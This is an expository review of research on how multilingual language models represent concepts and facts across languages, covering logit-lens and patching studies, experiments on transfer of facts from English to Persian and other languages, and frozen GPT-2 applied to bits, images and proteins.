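$$p^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(U h^{(\ell)}\right)$$

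Here $h^{(\ell)}$ is the list of numbers for the last token after layer $\ell$, $U$ contains one output embedding for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. These probabilities are roughly what the model would predict if the remaining layers did nothing.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the lens to Llama 2, a family of Meta models whose training text was about 90% English. In one task, the prompt gives four French words with their Chinese translations and then the French word "fleur" alone. The model correctly continues with the Chinese word for "flower", but in the middle layers the lens returns the English word.

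In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the lens's output was almost random up to about layer 40. The English word was the most likely from layer 41 to 70, and the Chinese word became the most likely only in the last ten layers. The same order appeared when the model filled a gap in a Chinese sentence, so it isn't specific to translation.

Wendler and colleagues conclude that the model's middle layers work with concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. They don't accept the simple account in which the model translates into English, works in English and translates back. The lens always returns some token, even when the representation doesn't stand for any particular word, so an English token may simply be the nearest one. They measured how closely the representation lined up with the output embeddings as a whole, on a scale where an average token would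 score 100%. It scored about 20% in the layers where the lens returned English and rose to 30% when the lens switched to Chinese, so most of the representation was information that the lens can't read.

### English or the main training language

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue for a more English-centred view. They had four models write sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and used the lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in an earlier layer. When the models wrote in Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama 3.1 and 41% in Aya 23, the model with the most varied training languages. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but words such as "the" and "of" rarely did in Llama or Aya.

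Schut and colleagues also tested the effect of English directly by steering, which means adding a list of numbers to a middle layer to push the output towards a topic. A list for "animal" comes from comparing the model's representations of sentences with and without that word. Lists made from English sentences steered French or Mandarin output better than lists made from French or Mandarin sentences. They argue that in a truly universal space, the language of the sentences should make little difference.

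Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* that a model maps inputs with the same meaning to similar representations in its middle layers, whatever their form, and that the main training language "anchors" this shared space. The term "semantic hub" comes from a theory that one region of the human brain integrates meaning from sight, hearing and the other senses. In a test on 5,260 English–Chinese sentence pairs, they found that a sentence and its translation had more similar representations than unrelated sentences did, most clearly in the middle layers.

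The choice of models separates the effect of English from that of the main training language. In Baichuan 2, whose main training language is Chinese, the pattern reversed, and the middle layers for English text were closer to Chinese words. BLOOM, whose training text was more balanced, had no clear intermediate language, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols without an obvious meaning. Its representations of translated sentences were still similar, so a shared space doesn't require English or any one language that the lens can identify.

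The hypothesis also covers inputs other than ordinary language. Llama's representations of "5+3" resembled those of "five plus three", which has the same numbers, but also those of "two plus six", which shares only its value. In a steering test, the researchers took sums such as "4=1+3" and used English number words to push the 3 down to 2. At the best settings, the model wrote "4=1+2+1" in over 90% of cases, so the change affected the rest of the calculation as well as the next digit. Models trained on pictures or sounds showed a similar pattern with those inputs.

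In their sentiment test, the difference between the representations of "Good" and "Bad" changed the tone of Spanish and Chinese text about as well as the equivalent Spanish and Chinese words did. Schut and colleagues found a stronger advantage for English, but the two groups used different models and tasks. Both results are hard to explain if models store concepts separately for each language.

Figures such as 71% depend on the method as well as on the model. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied several methods to the same representations, in up to 12 models and 27 languages. The logit lens gave English the most weight. A second lens, with a learned correction for each layer, favoured the language of the task. So did a third method, which ignores the vocabulary and finds the language whose typical representations are nearest. But the second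 lens may hide a real English stage, because it is trained to match the model's final prediction, which is in the task language. The third method may partly pick up script or subject matter.

### Changing the concept and the language separately

Activation patching avoids the need to translate representations into words. The researcher runs a model on two prompts, copies the activations at one place from the first run into the second, and looks at how the output changes. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) did this with the 32-layer Llama 2 in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. The model had to translate "book" from German to Italian in the first prompt and "lemon" from French to Chinese in the second. They copied the representation of the last token from the first run into the second, one layer at a time.

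| Layer of the copy | Most likely output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

In the middle rows, the copy changed the output language but not the concept. So by layer 12, the last token already encoded the output language but not yet the word to translate.

This result still allows two explanations. The model could represent the concept separately from its language, or it could have a route from each language to each other one. Dumas and colleagues distinguished them by averaging. Suppose the representation of a word in language $i$ is the sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_i$. Averaging over $k$ languages then gives

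$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_i\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_i$$

The researchers averaged the model's internal representation of "book" over prompts with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian input, then put the result into the French-to-Chinese prompt. The model translated the word better with this average than with the representation from a single language. Averaging leaves the concept part unchanged and blurs the language parts together. If concept and language were inseparable, averaging should have garbled both. Six other models showed the same improvement.

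This is strong evidence that the languages share a common form, but that form could still be English. A model that first turned every word into English would also pass the averaging test, and English features would also work in its Chinese sentences. The evidence against a purely English form comes from BLOOM and Baichuan 2, and from the large part of Llama's representation that doesn't line up with any words.

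In Claude, the shared features for largeness connect more directly to the English words than to the French or Chinese ones, which depend more on language-specific features. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a multilingual representation with English as the default output.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, found a similar default by patching whole-sentence translation. They took sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in the other, and copied representations from the good runs into the bad ones. In a 34-layer version of Gemma 3, copying from a run with English output at layer 16 switched the output to English, and copying from an unrelated sentence worked equally well. The content of the sentence began to transfer only at layer 17, and the choice between other output languages came at about layer 24. In the Italian result of Dumas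 and colleagues, by contrast, a non-English output language came before the concept, so the order may depend on the model or the task.

Another test used multiple-choice reading questions that the model got right in one language and wrong in another. Copying the model's internal state from the stronger language at layer 17 raised accuracy in the weaker language to 71%, compared with 22% when the state was copied at layer 16. Copying the state from a different question gave 26%, which is about chance. But each answer is a single letter, so the copied state may have contained little more than that letter.

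### Grammar and partly separate circuits

A circuit is the set of parts in a model that carry out one computation. Grammar is a harder test for shared circuits than word meaning, because languages differ in which distinctions their grammar marks. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) looked for a single direction in a model's representations that controls a grammatical choice, such as "is" or "are" after "the man near the table". They then moved the representations of sentences in another language along that direction. Across 15 languages and four models, the effect carried over between languages well above the controls, which used unrelated words or other constructions. It was stronger between languages with similar grammar.

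*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) mapped the attention heads that matter for verb endings in 29 languages. The maps were similar among languages that conjugate verbs and much less similar for languages that don't, such as Chinese. English was in between, and closer to the conjugating languages in the third person singular, where it adds an ending ("she walks").

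A model may use the same parts differently in each language. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) examined how models complete a sentence with the right name. The circuits carried some signals common to all languages and others specific to one. They differed more between less related languages, though the paper compared only six language pairs. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) describes a core of parameters that matter in every language and others that matter mainly in one, with more overlap between English and French than between either and Chinese. None of these studies found a wholly separate circuit for each language.

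### Common words and stored facts

Words such as "small", "book" and "lemon" are an easy case for sharing concepts across languages. Each appears in similar contexts in a huge number of sentences in every major language, so training has many chances to link the versions. A fact about a minor politician may appear on only a few pages in a single language, which gives training fewer chances to link it to other languages. Dumas and colleagues note that they tested only very simple concepts, and none specific to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

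The closest evidence on facts concerns capital cities. Schut and colleagues traced where four models processed prompts such as "The capital of Canada is" in English, German, Dutch and French, and found that the important layers were similar. They could also blend the representations of the English and Dutch prompts without much loss of accuracy. But capitals are among the most repeated facts in any language, so a model could have learned them separately in each language and stored the copies in the same layers. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude works out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to Sacramento. The prompts were in English, so this shows how Claude combines facts but not whether it shares them across languages.

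Anthropic suggests that Claude can learn something in one language and apply it in another. For facts, the overlap between translated paragraphs is weak evidence of this, because the paragraph supplies the content and the model only has to represent it. A model could have one shared concept of Canada but store the fact that Ottawa is its capital separately for each language. It could also store the fact once, in a form that is easier to retrieve with a question in English than with one in Persian. Models do sometimes give a fact in one language but fail to give it in another.

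## English facts asked about in Persian

Oji and colleagues tested directly whether facts a model learned in English carry over to Persian. They deleted 500 facts from the Persian training text in several ways and measured how many the model could still give in Persian.

Oji and colleagues started with a model of 572 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, trained on 187 billion tokens of English text and code, with no Persian. They then continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian web text, mixed with about 8 billion tokens of English material so that the model would keep what it had learned. It mostly did, getting 55.2% of the facts right in English before the Persian training and between 51.6% and 54.2% afterwards, depending on the version. Persian is a demanding test of transfer because it uses a different script and shares almost no vocabulary with English.

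The 500 facts form a dataset named SIFT, with 25 for each of 20 relations, such as capital, continent, occupation and place of death. The subject is famous worldwide in 386 of them and belongs to the Persian-speaking world in the other 114. Claude proposed the facts and a native Persian speaker checked them. The Persian ones needed a lot of manual work, because Claude kept suggesting the same few subjects. Oji and colleagues left out names such as Iran and Microsoft, which appear so often that deleting every sentence about them would have distorted the training text.

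### How the test scores a fact

The model doesn't write an answer. It receives five finished sentences that differ only in the answer, for example "Albert Einstein passed away in Princeton" and four versions with a wrong place, such as Berlin. For a place of death, the wrong options include cities where the person lived late in life. Each sentence of $n$ tokens gets a score, which is the average log-probability that the model assigns to its tokens:

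$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Dividing by $n$ keeps a long place name from scoring lower only because it has more tokens. The researchers repeat this with five wordings of the sentence and average the scores. The model gets the fact right if Princeton has the highest average score. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. A native speaker wrote the Persian sentences from scratch, which avoids the awkward grammar of machine translation.

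The transfer score is the model's Persian accuracy on the facts that it gets right in English. In the version with every mention of the subjects deleted from the Persian text, the model got 51.6% of the 500 facts right in English, which is 258 facts. It got 20.6% right in both languages, which is 103 facts. The transfer score is therefore

$$\frac{20.6}{51.6} = \frac{103}{258} = 39.9\%$$

Of the 242 facts that the model missed in English, it got 59 (24.4%) right in Persian. Readers need this rate to interpret the transfer score, because that score also counts lucky guesses.

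### What the deletions changed

| Persian training text | Persian accuracy (%) | Transfer score (%) | Persian accuracy on facts missed in English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (English-only model) | 26.0 | 27.5 | 24.1 |
| Complete | 46.6 | 59.7 | 32.1 |
| Random sentences removed | 47.2 | 61.6 | 30.1 |
| Sentences with both subject and answer removed | 40.0 | 48.9 | 30.1 |
| All sentences with the subject removed | 32.4 | 39.9 | 24.4 |
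| Sentences with the subject replaced by neutral ones | 28.0 | 35.6 | 19.7 |

The English-only model scores 26.0% in Persian, somewhat above guessing, which Oji and colleagues use as the baseline. Training on the complete Persian text raises accuracy by 20.6 points. Removing every sentence about the tested subjects reduces the gain to 6.4 points, so more than two thirds of it came from Persian text that mentioned them. This removed 8.5% of the Persian tokens, but the smaller amount of text doesn't explain the drop. A control model trained with 7.8% of the tokens removed at random, but with every sentence about a tested subject or answer kept, did as well as the model trained on the complete text.

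A score on 500 questions has a standard error of about two points, so the 6.4-point gain over the floor is suggestive but not conclusive. Better evidence is that the model is right in Persian on 39.9% of the facts it gets right in English, but on 24.4% of the others. If this gap arose just because some facts are easier in any language, the English-only model should show the same gap. Its gap is only 3.4 points, so some knowledge did carry over from English.

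If the model scores 24.4% on facts that have not transferred, a transfer score of 39.9% means that roughly one in five of the facts it got right in English carried over to Persian. The true share may be a little higher, because some of the 258 English answers were lucky guesses, with no knowledge to transfer.

Deleting only the sentences that contain both subject and answer cut just 0.6% of the text, which was not enough. Of the facts it missed in English, the model still got 30.1% right in Persian, and those answers can hardly have come from English. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model learned them from neighbouring sentences, for example when one names Einstein and the next mentions Princeton. Any study that deletes facts sentence by sentence probably overstates transfer for this reason.

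The strictest deletion has the opposite weakness, because it removes the Persian spelling of "Einstein" along with the facts. The model then has to connect an unfamiliar string of Persian letters with an English name. To test whether this lowered accuracy, the researchers trained another version in which neutral sentences containing the name replaced the deleted ones. Accuracy should have risen if the unfamiliar name was the obstacle, but it fell to 28.0%. With question-and-answer wordings instead of statements, however, this version scored about three points higher than plain deletion, so the experiment doesn't settle whether seeing the name helps.

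Results varied a lot between relations, but each relation had 25 facts, so one fact changes accuracy by four percentage points. With the subjects deleted, Persian accuracy fell from 96% to 48% on which country a city is the capital of, and from 92% to 52% on continents. Accuracy on places of death stayed near or below the floor in both languages in every version. The model never learned that kind of fact even in English, so it probably had no knowledge of Einstein's death in Princeton to transfer.

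### Easy wrong answers and rare subjects

All these scores depend on how plausible the wrong answers are. Oji and colleagues scored every model a second time with wrong answers drawn at random from the other facts of the same relation. The Persian accuracy of the model with deleted subjects rose from 32.4% to 42.4%, and its transfer score from 39.9% to 49.9%. If they had used only these easier options, they would have reported that about half of the English facts transfer.

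The effect was largest for Persian subjects, where the transfer score rose from 25.0% with hard options to 55.2% with easy ones. Even the English-only model reached 44.2% on these subjects with easy options, probably by associating Persian names with Iranian answers.

With hard options, the transfer score was 41.5% for worldwide subjects and 25.0% for Persian ones. The 25.0% is about six facts out of 24, because the model got only 21.1% of the Persian-subject facts right in English. That is roughly what guessing would give, so the model had almost no English knowledge of these people and places to transfer. Their names appear a median of 284 times in the English training text, compared with 196,000 for the worldwide subjects.

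Across all subjects, the transfer score rose with the number of English mentions. It was near the floor below 1,000 mentions and 46–51% between 100,000 and 10 million. Frequency in English is therefore necessary for transfer in this model, but not sufficient. For subjects with one to ten million English mentions, the model trained on the complete Persian text scored 82%, and the model whose Persian training text never mentioned them scored 51%.

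The same dependence on frequency appears in a larger model with ordinary training. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied OLMo, a seven-billion-parameter model whose training text is public. For 1,197 facts in 12 languages, the study counted the training documents that contain both the subject and the answer. The logarithm of this count correlated at 0.93 with the probability that the model states the fact correctly, regardless of language.

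Liu and colleagues credit English for most of the facts that were recalled correctly despite being rare in a language. These were typically facts involving names. Frequency also predicted recall less well in French, Spanish, Catalan and Turkish, which use the Latin alphabet, than in languages with other scripts. A name like "Paris" is the same string in English and French, so a model asked in French can use the English fact directly. This is a shallow form of transfer, and it isn't available between English and Persian, which write names in different scripts.

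Liu and colleagues also measured cross-lingual consistency, the number of facts a model gets right in both languages divided by the number it gets right in at least one. For the model with deleted subjects, this gives 103 out of 317, or 32%. With the complete Persian text it would be 46%. In OLMo, consistency with English closely followed accuracy in the other language, because the model could almost always give a fact in English if it could give it in, say, Korean. Most of the inconsistency therefore came from facts the model could give only in English.

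### Invented facts and separate vocabularies

The Persian experiment taught the model its two languages one after the other, and learning both together might lead to more sharing. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, tested this by training models from scratch on half English and half Arabic or Russian text. They made up 2,048 facts, such as that a company named Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and inserted documents about each one. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. Because nobody had written about Cultramive before, the researchers knew every exposure. They then fitted a line to the model's accuracy on questions in language $A$,

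$$\text{accuracy}_A = \alpha + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B$$

where $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of exposures in the two languages. The ratio $\beta_B/\beta_A$ is the value of one foreign exposure relative to a native one.

In a model with 360 million parameters, the ratio was 0.9% for English and Arabic, so about 110 documents in one language had the same effect as one document in the other. It was 1.9% for English and Russian. In a seven-billion-parameter model, the ratio for English and Arabic was 5.9%, which is higher but still very low. A straight line is a crude fit, since models learn more from the first few exposures than from later ones. The facts are also simple, and the numbers come from the range below 1,000 mentions, where Oji and colleagues found almost no transfer too. Transfer might be greater for more famous subjects.

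To find the cause, Gaber and colleagues removed every difference between the languages except the tokens. They gave each English token a second number and treated the renumbered text as another language with the same grammar and words. The ratio was −2.6%, which is zero apart from noise, and it was also about zero in the larger model. This is surprising because in the Fake-English experiment by K and colleagues, a similar change barely hurt bilingual models at judging how two sentences relate. The ability to compare sentences seems to transfer between vocabularies even when facts don't.

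Facts transferred better when matching tokens shared more of their embeddings. The ratio was 8.6% with 20% of each embedding shared and 82.7% with half shared. In tests on real languages, replacing each Arabic word with an English equivalent, while keeping Arabic word order and grammar, raised the ratio from 0.9% to 12.6%. The same treatment of Russian gave 23.3%. Spelling the Arabic words in Latin letters had no effect, and using a dictionary with shuffled entries helped little (3.0%). Transfer improves when the same token has the same meaning in both languages, but in the real-language tests most of the value of a foreign exposure was still lost.

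### Facts known mainly in one language

Both sets of experiments used small models, so they leave open whether today's much larger models do better. Nobody outside the companies that train those larger models can delete facts from their training text, so Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, looked for facts that probably appear there in only one language. They took Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages. Of the 12 Wikipedias, for instance, only the German one has an article on Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt's characters in German. From such articles they made 384 questions and translated each into all 12 languages.

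The transfer score that Oji and colleagues used comes from this study. Here it is the share of the questions a model answers correctly in the fact's own language that it also answers correctly in another language. The best models of early 2025, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro, scored 67% and 65%. Four open models with seven to nine billion parameters scored between 17% and 40%. Larger models mostly know more facts in the first place. In the Qwen 2.5 series, the transfer score rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters, and a model five times that size scored only about seven points higher.

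Script again made a large difference. With Gemini 2.0 Pro, every fact available in German was also available in Indonesian, which is unrelated to German but uses the same alphabet. Only 23.5% of the facts available in Portuguese were also available in Japanese.

The 65% is not directly comparable with the 39.9% in the Persian experiment. ECLeKTic asks for a written answer, so a guess rarely succeeds, which makes its scores more impressive. But even if a language has no Wikipedia article on a fact, other web pages in that language may still mention it. Some of the apparent transfer is therefore probably direct learning, which the deletions in the Persian study were meant to exclude.

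Goldman and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasing amounts of help.

| What the model received | Transfer score (%) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 62.3 |
| Advice to use knowledge from other languages | 64.4 |
| The name of the fact's own language | 70.0 |
| The title of the Wikipedia article | 75.8 |
| The article's text in its own language | 96.0 |

The last row shows that the model has little trouble reading German and answering in Hindi. Its difficulty is in retrieving the fact from its weights. *Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with newer models and with facts too recent for the models to have learned. When one of two supplied Wikipedia articles contained the answer, commercial models up to GPT-5.5 did about equally well whichever language the question was in. Three open models with eight billion parameters lost 12 to 18 points when the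 question was in English and the answer was in the other language's article. But when the two articles contradicted each other, models tended to follow the one in the language of the question.

### Missing facts and facts that are hard to reach

A model can answer wrongly because a fact isn't in its weights or because the question fails to bring it out. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate these causes within a single language. They tested whether a model had stored each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia by giving it the original passage up to the point where the answer appears, and whether it could recall the fact by asking ordinary questions about it.

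GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts by this measure, but they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them when they had to answer immediately. Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages, nearly the same share as from the most-visited ones, but it could recall only 63.3% of those it had stored, compared with 84.6% for popular facts. When the models could reason before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall immediately.

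Supplying the original passage may be too generous a test, since a strong model can sometimes work out an answer from a hundred words of context. Still, the facts were selected to be hard to guess, and the difference between rare and popular facts is large. Model size also matters. Gemma 3 with one billion parameters failed to store 85% of the facts, so many facts are missing from a model as small as the one in the Persian study.

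That can't be the whole explanation for the facts counted in a transfer score, because the model has just given them in English (apart from lucky guesses). The Persian test also makes recall easier than an open question would, since the right answer is among the five options. Calderon and colleagues found that some facts that models couldn't give when a question was reversed were no harder than others to pick from a list. Models still missed most of the English facts in Persian, even with the answer among the options, which suggests that the link from the Persian wording to the stored fact is very weak or absent.

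If a model knows a fact but the language of the question keeps it from answering, going through another language should help. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) tested this on ECLeKTic in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*. The model answered 38.4% of questions correctly when asked directly, and 53.1% when it first reasoned about which language was likely to have the information, answered in that language and translated back. Always going through English gave 47.6%, and reasoning in the language of the question gave 44.6%, so the extra reasoning explains less than half of the 14.7-point gain.

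In one example, the model was asked in Italian where the Argentine legal scholar Rubén Saúl Stiglitz earned a law degree. Going through English, it answered the University of Buenos Aires, a reasonable guess for any Argentine lawyer. Going through Spanish, it correctly answered the National University of La Plata.

With 13 attempts and a method for choosing among the answers, accuracy rose to 59.3%, compared with 50.6% for 13 attempts in the question's own language. At least one of the 13 answers was right for 81.7% of the questions, but this overstates the model's knowledge because each attempt is another chance to guess correctly. Repeated attempts without any change of language reached 71.6% by the same measure.

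The method also raised accuracy from 54.6% to 70.4% on a second dataset, CLIKE, whose facts appear in Wikipedia in every language tested. Models therefore have trouble recalling facts even when Wikipedia covers them in the question's language. When the model explored all the languages, pairs of answers to the same question agreed 74.1% of the time, up from 49.8%. Higher accuracy alone would have raised agreement to about 68%.

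These results fit both the low transfer scores and the high rates of storage. A model that has to switch to Spanish to recall where Stiglitz studied has stored the fact, but in a form tied to Spanish. Switching works because models can translate between many languages, which can make up for training that left the facts unconnected. But the model has to pick Spanish as the language to try, and it has to have learned the fact in Spanish. Gaber and colleagues add that a model that stores each fact once per language wastes capacity, however it answers questions later. They expect the problem to extend to other kinds of data, such as pictures.

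Skills also depend partly on language. In *Skill Issue*, Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (2026) had three open models with roughly four billion parameters play simple games against themselves, giving each side the game in a different one of eight languages. The boards, cards and rules were identical, so neither language should have had an advantage. On average, all three models played best in English, and Hebrew was among the weakest languages.

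Part of the loss came from the language the model reasoned in. Gemma 4 did worst at noughts and crosses when it received the game in German. Its average margin of wins over losses was −0.22, compared with +0.25 in English. When it received the game in German but reasoned in English, the margin was +0.20.

Nim, a game in which players take turns removing objects from piles, has a complete winning strategy. Qwen 3 and Ministral 3 often mentioned that strategy in English but much less often in Arabic and Hebrew. Most of the mentions in Arabic and Hebrew came from the few games in which the model switched to the Latin alphabet partway through its reasoning.

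## GPT-2 with frozen weights on bit strings, images and proteins

Lu and colleagues gave GPT-2 bit strings, images and protein sequences, and kept its attention and feedforward layers unchanged after its training on text. Persian and English texts describe the same world, so a fact learned in one language can be true and useful in the other. Random bits don't describe anything, so if a language model helps with them, its knowledge of facts and word meanings can't be the reason.

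### The parts that change

"Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines" tested GPT-2 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs that a model has to sort into ten classes, such as ships and frogs. For this task, training updated about 107,000 of GPT-2's 124 million weights.

| Trained part | Weights | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Input layer | 13,056 | Turns each 4-by-4 patch of pixels into a list of 768 numbers, the length of a GPT-2 word embedding |
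| Position embeddings | 49,152 | Mark where each of the 64 patches stands in the sequence |
| Layer norm | 36,864 | Rescales and shifts the numbers that enter each frozen part |
| Output layer | 7,680 | Turns the last patch's final list into ten scores, one per class |

Layer norm does more than its size suggests. Twice in every layer, GPT-2 standardises a token's list of numbers $x$ and then applies a learned adjustment:

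$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the numbers in the list, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ contain 768 trainable numbers each. The symbol $\odot$ means that each number in the list has its own multiplier in $\gamma$. Training can raise some multipliers and lower others to strengthen the inputs that suit the new task, without changing the frozen computation that follows.

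When Lu and colleagues trained only the output layer, GPT-2 scored 25% on CIFAR-10 and a copy with random weights scored 20%. Training the layer norm as well raised GPT-2 to 54% and the random copy to 46%. Training the input layer too raised the scores to 60% and 56%, and training the position embeddings raised them to 68% and 62%. Pretraining on text gave GPT-2 a lead of four to eight points at every stage, but most of both models' accuracy came from adjusting what went into the frozen layers.

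In this setup, GPT-2 never receives the names of the ten classes, such as "frog," and its output layer is new, so anything it learned about frogs from text has no obvious way to help.

### Scores at equal size

The bit tasks are artificial. In bit memory, the model receives five random strings of 1,000 bits, then one of them again with about half of its bits hidden, and must restore the full string. In bit XOR, it receives two strings of five bits and reports the positions where they differ. MNIST consists of handwritten digits. In the protein task, the model reads a chain of amino acids and picks the shape it folds into from 1,195 possibilities. The test proteins come from evolutionary groups absent from the training data.

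The next table compares frozen 12-layer models that differ in where their weights came from. Lu and colleagues trained the same small parts of each model. All scores are percentages.

| Source of the frozen weights | Bit memory | Bit XOR | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Protein folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text (GPT-2) | 100 | 100 | 98.0 | 68.2 | 12.7 |
| Random | 75.8 | 100 | 91.7 | 61.7 | 9.3 |
| Random, with GPT-2's average and spread in each layer | 100 | 100 | 97.2 | 56.5 | 11.0 |
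| Training on bit memory | 100 | 100 | 97.8 | 62.6 | 7.8 |
| Training on images | 100 | 100 | 97.8 | 72.5 | 7.5 |

Most of the CIFAR-10 score comes from the architecture and the small trained parts. Guessing would get 10% right. The model with random weights scores 51.7 points above that and the text-trained model 58.2, so the random model achieves almost nine tenths of the text-trained model's gain over guessing. It achieves about three quarters of the gain on protein folds and all of it on bit XOR, although the text-trained model learned XOR in about a fortieth of the training steps.

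Attention explains part of what a random model can do. Lu and colleagues ran the same test with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one token at a time and has no attention. Even with the transformer's position embeddings and shortcuts between layers, it reached only 43.5% on CIFAR-10 and 50% on XOR, the chance level for XOR.

Random weights with GPT-2's average and spread solved the bit memory task completely, so success on it did not require text training. The default random model scored 75.8%, barely above the 75% that a model would get by copying the visible half of the string and guessing the rest, so it remembered almost nothing of the hidden half. It lacked a suitable scale for its weights, which has nothing to do with language.

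Compared with the better of the two random versions, text training adds 6.5 points on CIFAR-10, 1.7 on protein folds and 0.8 on MNIST. Image training adds 10.8 points on CIFAR-10, as expected, but the image-trained model does worse than random weights on proteins. Lu and colleagues suggest that proteins are more like language, since they consist of discrete units with a kind of grammar. The evidence for this is thin, because all the protein scores are low and the protein task is the only one for which they tuned the frozen model's training settings.

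### Frozen or fully trained

The paper's best-known claim is that frozen GPT-2 performs about as well as a transformer trained in full on each task. On CIFAR-10, the frozen model scored 72.1% and the fully trained one 70.3%, but the frozen model had 36 layers and 774 million weights, while the fully trained one had three layers. With 12 layers, the frozen model scored 68.2%, below the fully trained one. A frozen 36-layer model with random weights scored 65.7%.

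Lu and colleagues took three of the other rivals' scores from earlier papers. They explain that larger transformers were hard to train in full on such small datasets. Unfreezing all 12 layers of GPT-2 lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 68.2% to 32.9%. Unfreezing only the feedforward layers and the last attention layer raised it to 80.0%, so freezing those layers reduced accuracy even in their own experiments.

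Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, traced the collapse to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Lu and colleagues had used 0.001 for every task except proteins, and appear to have run each setting once. Rothermel and colleagues tried rates from 0.000001 to 0.01, chose the best on separate validation data, and averaged three runs. They retested four tasks with the 12-layer model, including a harder version of CIFAR-10 and ListOps. In the harder CIFAR-10, the model receives a greyscale image one pixel at a time, as 1,024 tokens. In ListOps, it must compute the result of nested operations such as finding the largest of several numbers.

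| Version of GPT-2 | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, pixel by pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random weights | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Frozen, text-trained | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Fully trained from random weights | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| Fully trained from text-trained weights | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

Full training outperformed freezing the weights on all four tasks, mostly by a wide margin, which refutes the claim that a frozen language model is as good as a trained one. Frozen text-trained weights still beat frozen random ones, but the size of the gap changed. On MNIST it shrank from 6.3 points to 0.5, so most of the original difference came from an unsuitable learning rate. On the pixel-by-pixel task it grew from 2.5 points to 10.5. The ListOps scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because the original code cut off long inputs and dropped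 the closing brackets, which made many of the problems impossible to solve.

When all the weights were trained, starting from a model pretrained on text clearly helped only on the pixel-by-pixel task. This may be because that task has by far the longest image sequences, and a model pretrained on text has already learned to connect distant tokens.

*Better Together* (2025) reports a similar result on a larger scale. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, an image classifier that started from BERT's weights beat one trained from scratch, both with a frozen body and with full fine-tuning. The paper attributes this to BERT's semantic knowledge, but a comparison with training from scratch can't establish that without a control such as synthetic pretraining.

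### Heads that match tokens

Bektursun looked inside Gemma 4 31B for anything that text training contributes to tasks without words. The experiments put small trainable layers around a frozen block of six of the model's 60 layers and tested it on strings longer than those in training. The table gives the share of wrong bits, where guessing would give 0.50.

| Task | Frozen Gemma | Frozen random transformer | Small transformer trained from scratch |
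|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a string | 0.18 | 0.28–0.31 | 0.07 |
| Binary addition | 0.21 | 0.38 | not tested |
| Cellular automaton (each new bit depends on two neighbours) | 0.25 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.16 |
| Recalling the item paired with a cue | 0.05 | not tested | 0.43 |
| Matching brackets | 0.03 | not tested | 0.001 |

Text-trained weights again beat random ones in every comparison. Recall, which amounts to finding an earlier token that matches the current one, was the only task on which the frozen layers clearly beat a small network trained on the task itself.

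Bektursun then switched off the 192 attention heads in the block one at a time and measured how much performance on each task dropped. A separate test on 95 English sentences measured how strongly each head attends to earlier occurrences of the same word. Four of the five heads that mattered most for the bit tasks also ranked in the top fifth for matching English words. Under a conservative test, the probability of such an overlap by chance is about 1.3%. With only those four heads active, however, the model did no better than guessing, so they are a small part of what it needs for the tasks. Token matching, which resembles the copying rule of an induction head, is useful for both words and bits.

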